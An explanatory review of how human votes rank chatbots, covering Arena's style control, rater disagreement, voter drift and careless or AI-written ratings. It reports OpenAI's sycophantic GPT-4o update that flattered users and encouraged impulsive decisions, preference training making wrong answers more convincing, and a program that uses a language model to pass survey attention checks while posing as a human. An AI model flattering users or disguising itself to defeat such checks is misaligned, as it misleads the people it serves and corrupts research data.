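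The program estimates the strengths and the weights together. The same two models are compared many times, and which one writes the longer answer varies. If each tends to win when its answer is longer, the program attributes the extra wins to length, and a model that always writes long answers gets less credit for its wins.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and no other feature exceeded 0.031. An answer that is one unit longer than its rival (probably one standard deviation, as is usual after such rescaling) gains about 43 points on Arena's scale, which raises a 50% win rate to 56%. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, so they seemed appealing mostly because answers with lists are longer.

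After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the weights for these style effects stayed fairly stable in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI also applies style control on a rival leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

Length and layout can be part of what makes an answer good, as LMSYS concedes. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and a proof with all its steps is longer and better than a bare result. LMSYS's regression can't distinguish voters who like long answers from voters who like what the extra words contain, so a thorough model may lose points it earned. But if models ramble when they don't know the answer, the longer answer will often be the worse one, and the regression will instead understate how much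 voters like length for its own sake.

A randomised experiment could separate these effects, for instance by showing voters the same answer with and without padding. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials. Until someone does, both versions of the score are worth publishing. A company choosing a chatbot for the public may want to know which one people prefer, including its layout. A reader who cares about substance will find the corrected score more useful, though it still isn't a measure of accuracy, because it reflects every reason for liking an answer except the four that LMSYS counted.

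The right correction also varies with the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it returned its web-search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry fit while it studied why.

### Confidence and friendliness

Tone also influences voters, and it is harder to measure than the number of headings. In an early experiment, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive answers, and their overall preference scores underweighted factual errors and inconsistency.

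Asking about errors separately does not remove this bias, because in the same experiment, assertiveness also distorted the annotators' marking of errors. The models used are now old, but the preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive fits the later finding, described in the previous section, that such training made wrong answers more convincing.

Arena later extended its style control to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to label each reply from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suspects is due to prompts like "Roast me", which ask for an insult. As with length, these are correlations, and the friendlier models may also have been better models.

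### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

A developer who knows what voters like can build a model that gives it to them. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights, but the version that had appeared near the top of Arena's leaderboard was a different, "experimental" one. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, tested the public version and changed its rules.

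By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gaps between models were often tiny, as the article notes, so the fall in rank exaggerates the difference. The experimental version also lost places when Arena controlled for style, emoji and tone, which suggests that these had raised its rank. Every visitor could have voted honestly for the answers of a model that the public would never get. Whether developers may test many variants privately and publish only the best is a separate question.

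OpenAI made a similar mistake with its own users. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The automated tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

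Users' approval had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

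A thumbs-up records whether one reply pleased one person at that moment. Each flattering reply can earn one, even if a month of such replies harms the person. A larger A/B test with the same buttons would probably have given OpenAI more confidence in the update. OpenAI instead added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good.

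### The left-hand answer and the same maker

Other biases come from how a site presents the answers. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons. Partway through the conversation, the visitor sees two answers from randomly chosen models and picks one or skips. On 12 May Arena announced that these votes would count. It also reported that voters favoured the model on the left, and favoured models made by the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns.

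These biases affect scores differently. If the site places models left and right at random, a habit of choosing the left-hand answer helps every model equally often and, like careless voting, only narrows the gaps between scores. The same-maker advantage gives more help to companies whose models are more popular in ordinary chats. If 40% of the chats began with one company's models, that company's models would have the advantage in far more contests than a small laboratory's.

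Arena corrected for both biases as it does for style, by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit. One term applies to contests that began as ordinary chats and absorbs the preference for the response on the left. The other applies when a model has the same maker as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The fit estimates the size of each effect and removes it from the models' scores. The announcement doesn't give either size, so outsiders can't tell how much the correction matters.

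The same-maker effect may also not be a fault in the voters. LMArena had seen something similar in 2025, when visitors who kept chatting after a vote got two new models that continued from the winning answer. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the winning answer came from another Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed. A model may write better continuations of text that resembles its own. Visitors who have chosen to chat with one company's model may also like that company's style. If the model does write better continuations, the correction removes a real difference in quality, though that difference depends on the conversation and is weak evidence of the model's general quality.

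### Voters who become harder to please

These biases all affect which answer a voter prefers, but voters can also change their minds about what is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for such a change in Arena's public records from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only contests between models that had not changed, either because the developer had published a dated, fixed version or the weights were public. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

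For each pair of models, the researchers tracked the share of voters who pressed "both are bad". The regression gave each pair its own baseline, so the arrival of better or worse models could not produce a trend. The share averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Voters judged fourteen pairs often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

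Voters' choices between the models were much steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change (0.00 points a month, give or take about two points over the whole period). It had fallen by as much as 9 points during 2023, but that estimate is based on few votes and a small set of early models. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ordinary ties stayed flat.

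Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a threshold r for what is acceptable. Then

- if max(q_A, q_B) < r, the voter presses "both are bad";
- otherwise the voter picks the answer with the higher q.

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first. If the threshold rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, though the first is still better. Raising the threshold may change the ranking of models because it removes some contests from the decisive votes. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stays the same only if it would have won the removed contests about as often as those that remain.

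Harder prompts, unannounced changes in how companies ran the models, and a redesigned voting page could each have caused the same rise. The researchers tested these explanations and then tracked individual voters.

| Votes compared, always on unchanged pairs | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content and difficulty, and for the conversation | 1.57 |
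| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Only within periods when the voting page did not change | 1.03 |
| The same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise remains in every test, though some adjustments shrink it. A change in who visits the site can't explain it either, since the same voters became harsher. Newcomers were harsher too, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere. Voters were not harsher in the contest right after they saw a strong model, which is consistent with standards that change slowly with experience.

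The evidence on individual voters is somewhat indirect. Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office. Its records also lack the text of prompts and answers, so people may have made harder requests in ways the available labels miss. A voter who notices more flaws would also look the same in the records as one who has raised their threshold, and Chen and colleagues count both as becoming pickier.

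Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved enough that a typical one from the end would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from the start. The raw share of "both are bad" votes is therefore not a reliable measure of progress.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this in eighteen unchanged models that each had many votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only contests between *other* unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become in each month, then subtracted that amount from the model's own results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models seemed to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three still did, and one seemed to be improving.

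The drift can still affect relative scores. Suppose a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings. If 70% of the votes on a pair are decisive and the better model wins two thirds of them, it leads by about 83 points. If voters grow pickier and only 55% of votes are decisive, the lead shrinks to about 64 points, even though the better model still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

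The study's data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising since. Chen and colleagues recommend continuing to include some fixed models or, better still, fixed pairs of answers, since old models still receive new prompts. They would also publish the uncorrected figures, because people's needs may really have grown. They suggest asking every voter both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. This would separate the two judgments but require more clicks from unpaid visitors.

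## Disagreement between careful raters

Careful raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual judgments behind two public datasets whose makers had released only combined verdicts. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. They favoured opposite answers on 39% of the pairs, not counting pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer, and the figure was 24%.

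### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Raters may disagree because they read an ambiguous prompt differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes what such a server is good at, while the other displays the database's command line and waits for input. To test whether ambiguity caused the disagreement, an organiser can ask raters what they took the prompt to mean, or reword it so that only one reading is possible and check whether the disagreement shrinks.

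Unclear instructions cause a similar problem, but they affect every item that depends on the missing rule. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had linguistics students label sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion, a judgement of a person, or an appreciation of a thing. In the sentence "You just tend to remember the occasional miss, you do," one student saw an implied criticism of the person, and another saw an assessment of the miss. The guidelines called for the overall meaning but did not specify whether stated or implied meaning should come first. Repeating the task with that rule added would show how much of the disagreement came from its absence.

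Raters can also weigh the same criteria differently. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Two raters might agree that the long answer is more thorough and the short one is easier to use, yet prefer different answers. Scoring thoroughness and ease of use separately would reveal this, because the raters' scores would match even though their overall choices differed.

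Some disagreements come from deeper differences in values. For example, one MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer is that there are none, and the other is a list. A rater who objects to the list on principle should make similar choices on related prompts, make the same choices again months later, and stand by them after hearing the other side.

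Raters also make plain mistakes. One of the linguistics students marked "And I remember we got really badly lost" as containing no evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues suspect tiredness or a lapse of attention, and expect the student would have noticed the mistake if a partner had pointed to the word "badly". A rater who made this kind of mistake should also answer differently on a second pass.

Researchers rarely ask raters to label the same items twice, even though people are less consistent than most studies assume. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

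*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) proposes another check, in which two new experts label a small sample with the same instructions and no time limit. If their labels also differ from the reference labels, the method attributes the errors to ambiguity in the task, which is valid only if the reference labels are right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated how common each cause of disagreement is by reading samples of disputed pairs and assigning one or more causes to each pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, were a cause in 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than rater mistakes.

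This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and a difference in length is easy to see whether or not it influenced them. Their scheme also has no category for disagreements caused by inattention. The evidence does show that there was a sensible reason to disagree about most of the disputed pairs.

### The four-student study

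Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out carelessness. They recruited four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students compared answers from four models to open-ended, subjective questions. They judged each pair on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style. (The paper's text mentions "four dimensions" but lists these five.)

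The published table gives values of Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance among several raters, from −12.15 to 27.16. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the entries must be kappa multiplied by 100. Here they are on the usual scale, with an average for each pair of models:

| Models compared | Thesis | Organisation | Reasoning | Perspectives | Writing style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
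| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Fourteen of the twenty rounded values lie between −0.10 and 0.10, and the overall average is 0.06. Fifteen are positive, so the students probably agreed slightly more often than they would have by chance. Agreement was a little higher when the two models came from the same maker and one was clearly newer or larger. This could be because the students disagreed more often when the answers were closer in quality. But the paper doesn't report the number of questions or any confidence intervals, so the pattern may be accidental.

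Four raters are enough to show that careful people with clear criteria can disagree, but too few to show how common this is, especially when all four study the same subject. Their votes are also weak evidence of which answer most careful people would prefer on any single question. If 60% of all careful people would prefer answer A, a group of four will have a majority for A just under half the time, split evenly about a third of the time, and have a majority for B about 18% of the time.

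The students could also have ranked the models the same way despite a kappa near zero. Suppose each student prefers GPT-4o on 70% of questions, but their choices on individual questions are independent. Any two students then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. All four would still rank GPT-4o first. The study therefore casts much more doubt on individual verdicts than on averages over many questions.

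An organiser who controlled quality by dropping raters who disagreed with the others could have justified dropping any of these four.

### Where agreement is higher

A much larger study also found limited agreement. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers. At each turn, five raters saw the writer's next line and an alternative, usually from a model, without being told which was which. They judged whether the two matched in content and in style, and whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue.

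The average Cohen's kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. How that compares with chance depends on the question. Five people choosing at random from a five-point scale would all agree on about one item in 600, but if the question is yes or no and each person says yes 80% of the time, all five would agree on about a third of the items by chance.

Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the raters disagreed. UPHELD included control items in which the alternative was either a random line or a rephrased version of the writer's own line. The raters agreed most on these items, whereas raters who clicked without reading would have disagreed on them too.

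The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. The content scale runs from 1 for no overlap to 5 for the same content, but raters also got a tip to give incoherent text a 3. A rater who followed the scale and one who followed the tip would differ by two points. The instructions also allowed raters to call a line unreasonable for being "excessively wordy", without defining a length limit.

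In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), raters with training in linguistics marked whether each of eight faults was present in chatbot dialogues. Two raters read each of 100 dialogues in English, Chinese, French and Portuguese. The table shows the range across the four languages for seven of the faults.

| Fault | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| States something false | 94–96% | 0.74–0.84 |
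| Unsafe | 93–98% | 0.55–0.82 |
| Lacks common sense | 91–98% | 0.42–0.66 |
| Lacks empathy | 90–97% | 0.39–0.54 |
| Incoherent | 68–95% | 0.24–0.59 |
| Repetitive | 74–97% | 0.28–0.40 |
| Irrelevant | 77–92% | 0.26–0.45 |

Raw agreement was high for most of these judgments, which can make them look easy. The French raters agreed about repetition in 97% of dialogues, but their alpha (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.39 because they rarely marked the fault. With so few marked cases, one or two changed ratings could move alpha substantially, so Mendonça and colleagues left out confidence intervals.

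Agreement was highest on factual errors, which raters could look up, and fairly high on safety. It was lower on empathy and repetition, and in interviews several raters attributed their disagreements to personal opinion. But personal opinion can't explain all the disagreement. A dialogue counted as incoherent if the chatbot contradicted itself, which a reader can check, yet alpha for incoherence was as low as 0.24. The raters may have differed over how serious a contradiction had to be to count, in which case a clearer threshold would help.

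### One label or several

When raters disagree, an organiser has to decide what to record. One approach is adjudication, in which the raters discuss the item or an expert rules on it, and the dataset keeps one label. The alternative is to keep a soft label, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. Some researchers go further and model each rater separately.

The best argument for adjudication is that raters make mistakes, and a wrong answer is still wrong if 40% of raters miss the error. Even a majority of raters can be mistaken. On talks about entertainment, the linguistics students agreed with one another about as well as on any subject, but their agreement with a trained linguist was among the lowest. A soft label based on the students' answers would have assigned high confidence to a shared misunderstanding. The case for discussion is weaker than the case for expert rulings, since Imamovic and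 colleagues recommend discussion but their students never tried it. Discussion can also lead raters to adopt the most confident person's answer.

The best argument for soft labels is that adjudication discards information that nobody can recover. Suppose ten raters compare models A and B on two prompts. All ten prefer A on one prompt, and six prefer A on the other. The majority label is A both times. If 60% of raters prefer A on every prompt, majority labels give A a 100% win rate, the same as if every rater had preferred it. Soft labels give it a 60% win rate, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale.

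The method used to combine raters' votes can reverse a ranking. Suppose the same raters compare models A and B on ten prompts. On six prompts, 60% of them prefer A, and on the other four, everyone prefers B. A wins more prompts by majority vote, but B receives 64% of all the votes.

| Method | A's score on the six prompts | A's score on the four prompts | Total out of 10 | Result on Arena's scale |
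|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1 each | 0 each | 6.0 | A leads by 70 points |
| Soft labels | 0.6 each | 0 each | 3.6 | B leads by 100 points |

Suppose all ten prompts have a right answer, and 40% of raters missed B's error on six of them. Then A was right six times and B four times, so majority labels give the better result. If the six prompts instead ask for wedding toasts and the raters have different tastes, soft labels are better because B pleases more people overall. The choice between majority and soft labels therefore depends on why raters disagree, but a soft label records only how much they disagree.

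The statistical methods on each side build in different answers. Xu and Jurgens describe a family of models, going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, that assume a single true label z_i for each item. The chance that rater j gives answer y_ij is then

P(y_ij | z_i, a_j)

where a_j describes how often that rater makes each kind of mistake. The program estimates the true labels and the error rates together, so it interprets any departure from the estimated truth as unreliability. Newer models drop the true label and predict each person's answer from the item x_i and a description e_j of the rater, learned from that person's other answers:

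P(y_ij | x_i, e_j)

Here a rater who consistently dislikes long answers is considered predictable rather than unreliable, but this approach requires several judgments from the same person.

A compromise called NUTMEG estimates a separate true label for each demographic group. It treats disagreement within a group as error and disagreement between groups as a difference in perspective. This works only if careful raters in the same group would agree.

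Soft labels also need several raters per item. If 60% of careful people prefer A, a majority of five raters will still prefer B 32% of the time. With so few raters, a soft label is only a rough estimate of what the wider public thinks.

### Even splits on a leaderboard

Arena fits its scores to individual votes, not to the majority vote on each prompt, so if raters split 60/40 in favor of model A over model B, A's win rate is 60%. But A would have the same win rate if every rater preferred A on 60% of prompts and B on the rest.

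Zhao and colleagues would keep sincere but arbitrary votes, because an even split can correctly show that two models are equally good. But a split can also be even because half of the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Arena's scores are the same in both cases, although a company choosing a model might act differently in each. If the models are equally good, it can pick the cheaper one, but if its customers are divided, it might do better to offer both.

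Even splits can also hide real differences in skill. Suppose votes split evenly on 80% of prompts, and model A wins 80% of votes on the rest. A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56%, a lead of about 42 Elo points, but its lead on the remaining prompts is 241 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the prompts that best distinguish models. That would help a reader whose tasks resemble those prompts, but the 42-point lead is more useful to someone whose requests resemble the whole mixture.

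### Differences between groups and countries

If disagreement partly reflects values and tastes, scores may depend on who the raters are. Two early datasets let researchers study this. DICES (2023), from researchers at Google, contains many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations, along with the raters' backgrounds. PRISM (2024) surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers born or living in 75 countries and recorded their preferences among models' answers.

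In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what PRISM participants had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the responses, and people openly disagreed about safety restrictions and about how human a model should seem. The responses averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and a person who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it.

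Newer datasets are larger and more representative. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, in 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, against 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

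Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so some of these shifts are random. But randomness also affects the ethnic and political comparisons, so the larger shift by age probably reflects a real difference. The groups also agreed on some things, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

Other studies found smaller differences. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares models on marketing ideas, Australian and British raters tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat and Americans preferred OpenAI's o3. But the models' scores were close, and neither age nor gender significantly changed their ranking. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) reports that people preferred answers revised to reduce harm 66.8% of the time, and that location, language and experience did not significantly affect that overall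 preference.

Studies may miss some disagreement because raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using sets of answers written to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who has suffered a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models in English, nearly all of the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. If both answers are secular, a religious rater and a secular one may vote the same way, and a study will find no difference between them.

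Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" gave raters a wider choice, raising the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The method makes disagreement easier to see, but it also presents raters with answers that the models would rarely give unprompted, so a leaderboard of how models normally behave still has to use their ordinary answers.

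### Whose judgments count

An organiser who knows the raters' backgrounds can reweight their votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of votes from people under 35 and 45% from everyone else. If 80% of a site's raters are under 35, the model's overall win rate is 57%. If the organiser reweights the votes to match a population in which 35% of people are under 35, the win rate falls to about 50%.

Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match the American and British censuses. Nobody can do this reliably for Arena, because its voters are anonymous and self-selected, so its scores reflect the opinions of whoever votes. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants and so benefits if developers want representative panels, but the weakness they identify is real.

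A census is not a neutral choice either, because it suits a chatbot meant for all adults in those two countries but not a tool for Indian schools or professional programmers. Balanced recruitment does not settle disagreements within a group, and the Community Alignment survey found wide variation within every country. Xu and Jurgens also warn against inferring a person's view from their group's average.

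Statistics can show how a score changes with the weight given to each group of raters, but not which weights are right. Xu and Jurgens found that fairness research in this field mostly describes how well models match different groups and seldom addresses how well they should match them. In practice, whoever runs the evaluation sets the weights, often by choosing where to recruit raters. Publishing results for each group, as Petrova and colleagues did, at least lets readers apply weights that fit their own users.

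## Careless votes and answers written by chatbots

The four students in the previous section took as long as they liked and still disagreed. Many raters have much less reason to try. Some click without reading, and some paid workers now have a chatbot do the task.

### Why raters may not try

Zhao and colleagues point out that visitors come to an open platform mainly for free and easy access to models. Nothing they get depends on how well they vote. Arena may even encourage careless votes a little, since it reveals the models' names only after a vote, and a visitor who just wants the names can press any button.

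Paid workers can lose money by doing poor work or by taking too long. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) describes the conditions of people in the United States who label data, moderate content or rate the output of AI systems. For this report, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them.

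The sample was not random. The organisers tested the questions on union members, posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. In the invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, they said the answers would inform policy and support worker organisations. Workers with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may overstate how common the problems are.

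Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet a target time for each task, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. One worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video when the job took ten. At $14 an hour, close to the median for the survey's part-time employees, that comes to $7 per hour worked. Another recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Raters given too little time have to skim or work partly unpaid.

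Unclear standards further weaken the incentive to be careful. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics they had to meet to stay in good standing were completely clear. Several said they never learned why a task was rejected, so they couldn't tell whether more care would have helped. One former worker disputed a mark from a reviewer who didn't know the subject, and said managers often advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks rather than appeal.

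### What random votes do to a ranking

Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting using about 55,000 public Arena votes covering 64 models. They treated the recorded votes as the truth, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of them with random ones, and refitted the scores. The table shows how this affected the ranks of the three models they tracked.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
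|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places. That is surprising, because coin-flip votes should only narrow the gaps between scores. If a share r of the votes are coin flips and there are no ties, a true win rate of p becomes

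p′ = (1 − r)p + r/2

which is the same as p′ − ½ = (1 − r)(p − ½). Every lead over 50% shrinks by the same proportion, so a model that was ahead should stay ahead. On Arena's scale, large gaps shrink somewhat more than small ones. At r = 10%, a gap of 70 points loses about a tenth, while a gap of 400 points loses nearly a fifth and falls to about 327. This could slightly shift models that faced very different opponents, but it wouldn't normally reorder the table.

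The pattern in the results also looks like chance. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, whereas a steady effect would have moved it in the same direction both times. The three models together appeared in under 10% of the votes, or fewer than about 2,000 each on average. If one of them had 1,000 votes, randomising 100 of those would typically push its number of wins about five above or below the expected figure, which would change its score by 3 or 4 points on Arena's scale. That can move a model several places where many models have almost the same score.

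But ordinary sampling error is larger. With 1,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 points on Arena's scale, so the true ranks of such mid-ranked models were quite uncertain before anyone added random votes. The simulation is stronger evidence that ranks are fragile when scores are close than it is that careless voters distort them.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used the same dataset and found that the top rank was similarly fragile. Reversing three votes, chosen for their effect, put a different model first. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the overall order, but 30 votes are only 0.05% of the data, so this doesn't show what changing 10% would do. They also applied a stricter test across seven datasets, counting a swap only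 when the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped, which took 13 times as many changes on average.

Random votes shrink the measured gap between models, so detecting it takes more votes. If a fraction r of votes are random, the number required grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − r)², which is 1.23 when r is 10% and about 2 when it is 30%. This is a bigger problem for a panel that is paid per vote than for a platform with millions of votes.

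Careless visitors who glance at both answers may choose the longer one or the one with more headings instead of voting at random. Such votes would strengthen the biases towards length and layout, and unlike random votes, they could change the expected ranking of the models.

### How many votes are careless

Zhao and colleagues chose 1%, 5% and 10% for illustration. They knew of no way to estimate the true share, and later evidence is indirect.

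Arena's published win rates limit how large the share of careless votes could be. In the early contests between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b, the public preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time. If careless visitors voted at random, half of their votes went to Llama, so careless votes can't have made up more than about 38% of the total. One of the experts who checked those contests preferred GPT-4-Turbo 89% of the time. If careful visitors would have done the same, a careless share of about 20% would explain the difference. This estimate is very rough and ignores ties, and visitors who read carefully but missed Llama's mistakes would have produced the same gap.

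Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that voters did not become much more careless during the first part of 2024. The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, whereas more careless voting would have moved it towards 50%. The test can only detect a fairly large change. If attentive voters choose the stronger model 65% of the time, a rise of ten percentage points in careless voting would lower its share by only 1.5 points, which is within the study's margin of error. The flat trend also doesn't show how much carelessness there was to begin with.

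### Workers who ask a chatbot

Paid workers who want to save time can now use a chatbot instead of guessing. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise texts, a task that chatbots were already good at. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the figure might not apply to tasks less suited to chatbots.

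Hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Scale AI ran a programme that was supposed to use subject experts to help train Google's AI systems. According to internal documents described by Futurism, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded it with "spam", including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT.

These workers still had to copy the chatbot's text themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, removed that step by building a program that completes whole surveys. It sends each question to a language model, along with an invented person's age, education, income and all previous answers. It then enters the reply with realistic reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

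The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who aren't reading. On one question, humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Each completed survey cost about five cents, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Surveys often pay a dollar or more, so someone who ran many such programs undetected would make money.

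Westwood showed that such a program can pass a survey's checks, but did not show that many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate confuses three things: people who get help from a chatbot, software that completes a survey once someone gives it the link, and software that maintains its own panel account without human help. The last is much harder, because panels such as Prolific check people's identities and devices and track their behaviour across many surveys. One of the five critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful for interpreting the measurements.

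### How common it is now

Three recent studies measured AI use on crowd platforms, and their estimates for Mechanical Turk range from 16% to over 80%.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, data from July and August 2025 | At least one written answer that seemed to come from a chatbot | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Study funded by Prolific, released April 2026 | Signs that software completed the survey | About 16% | Under 1% |
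| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, published October 2026 | Failing any of five tests for AI | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |

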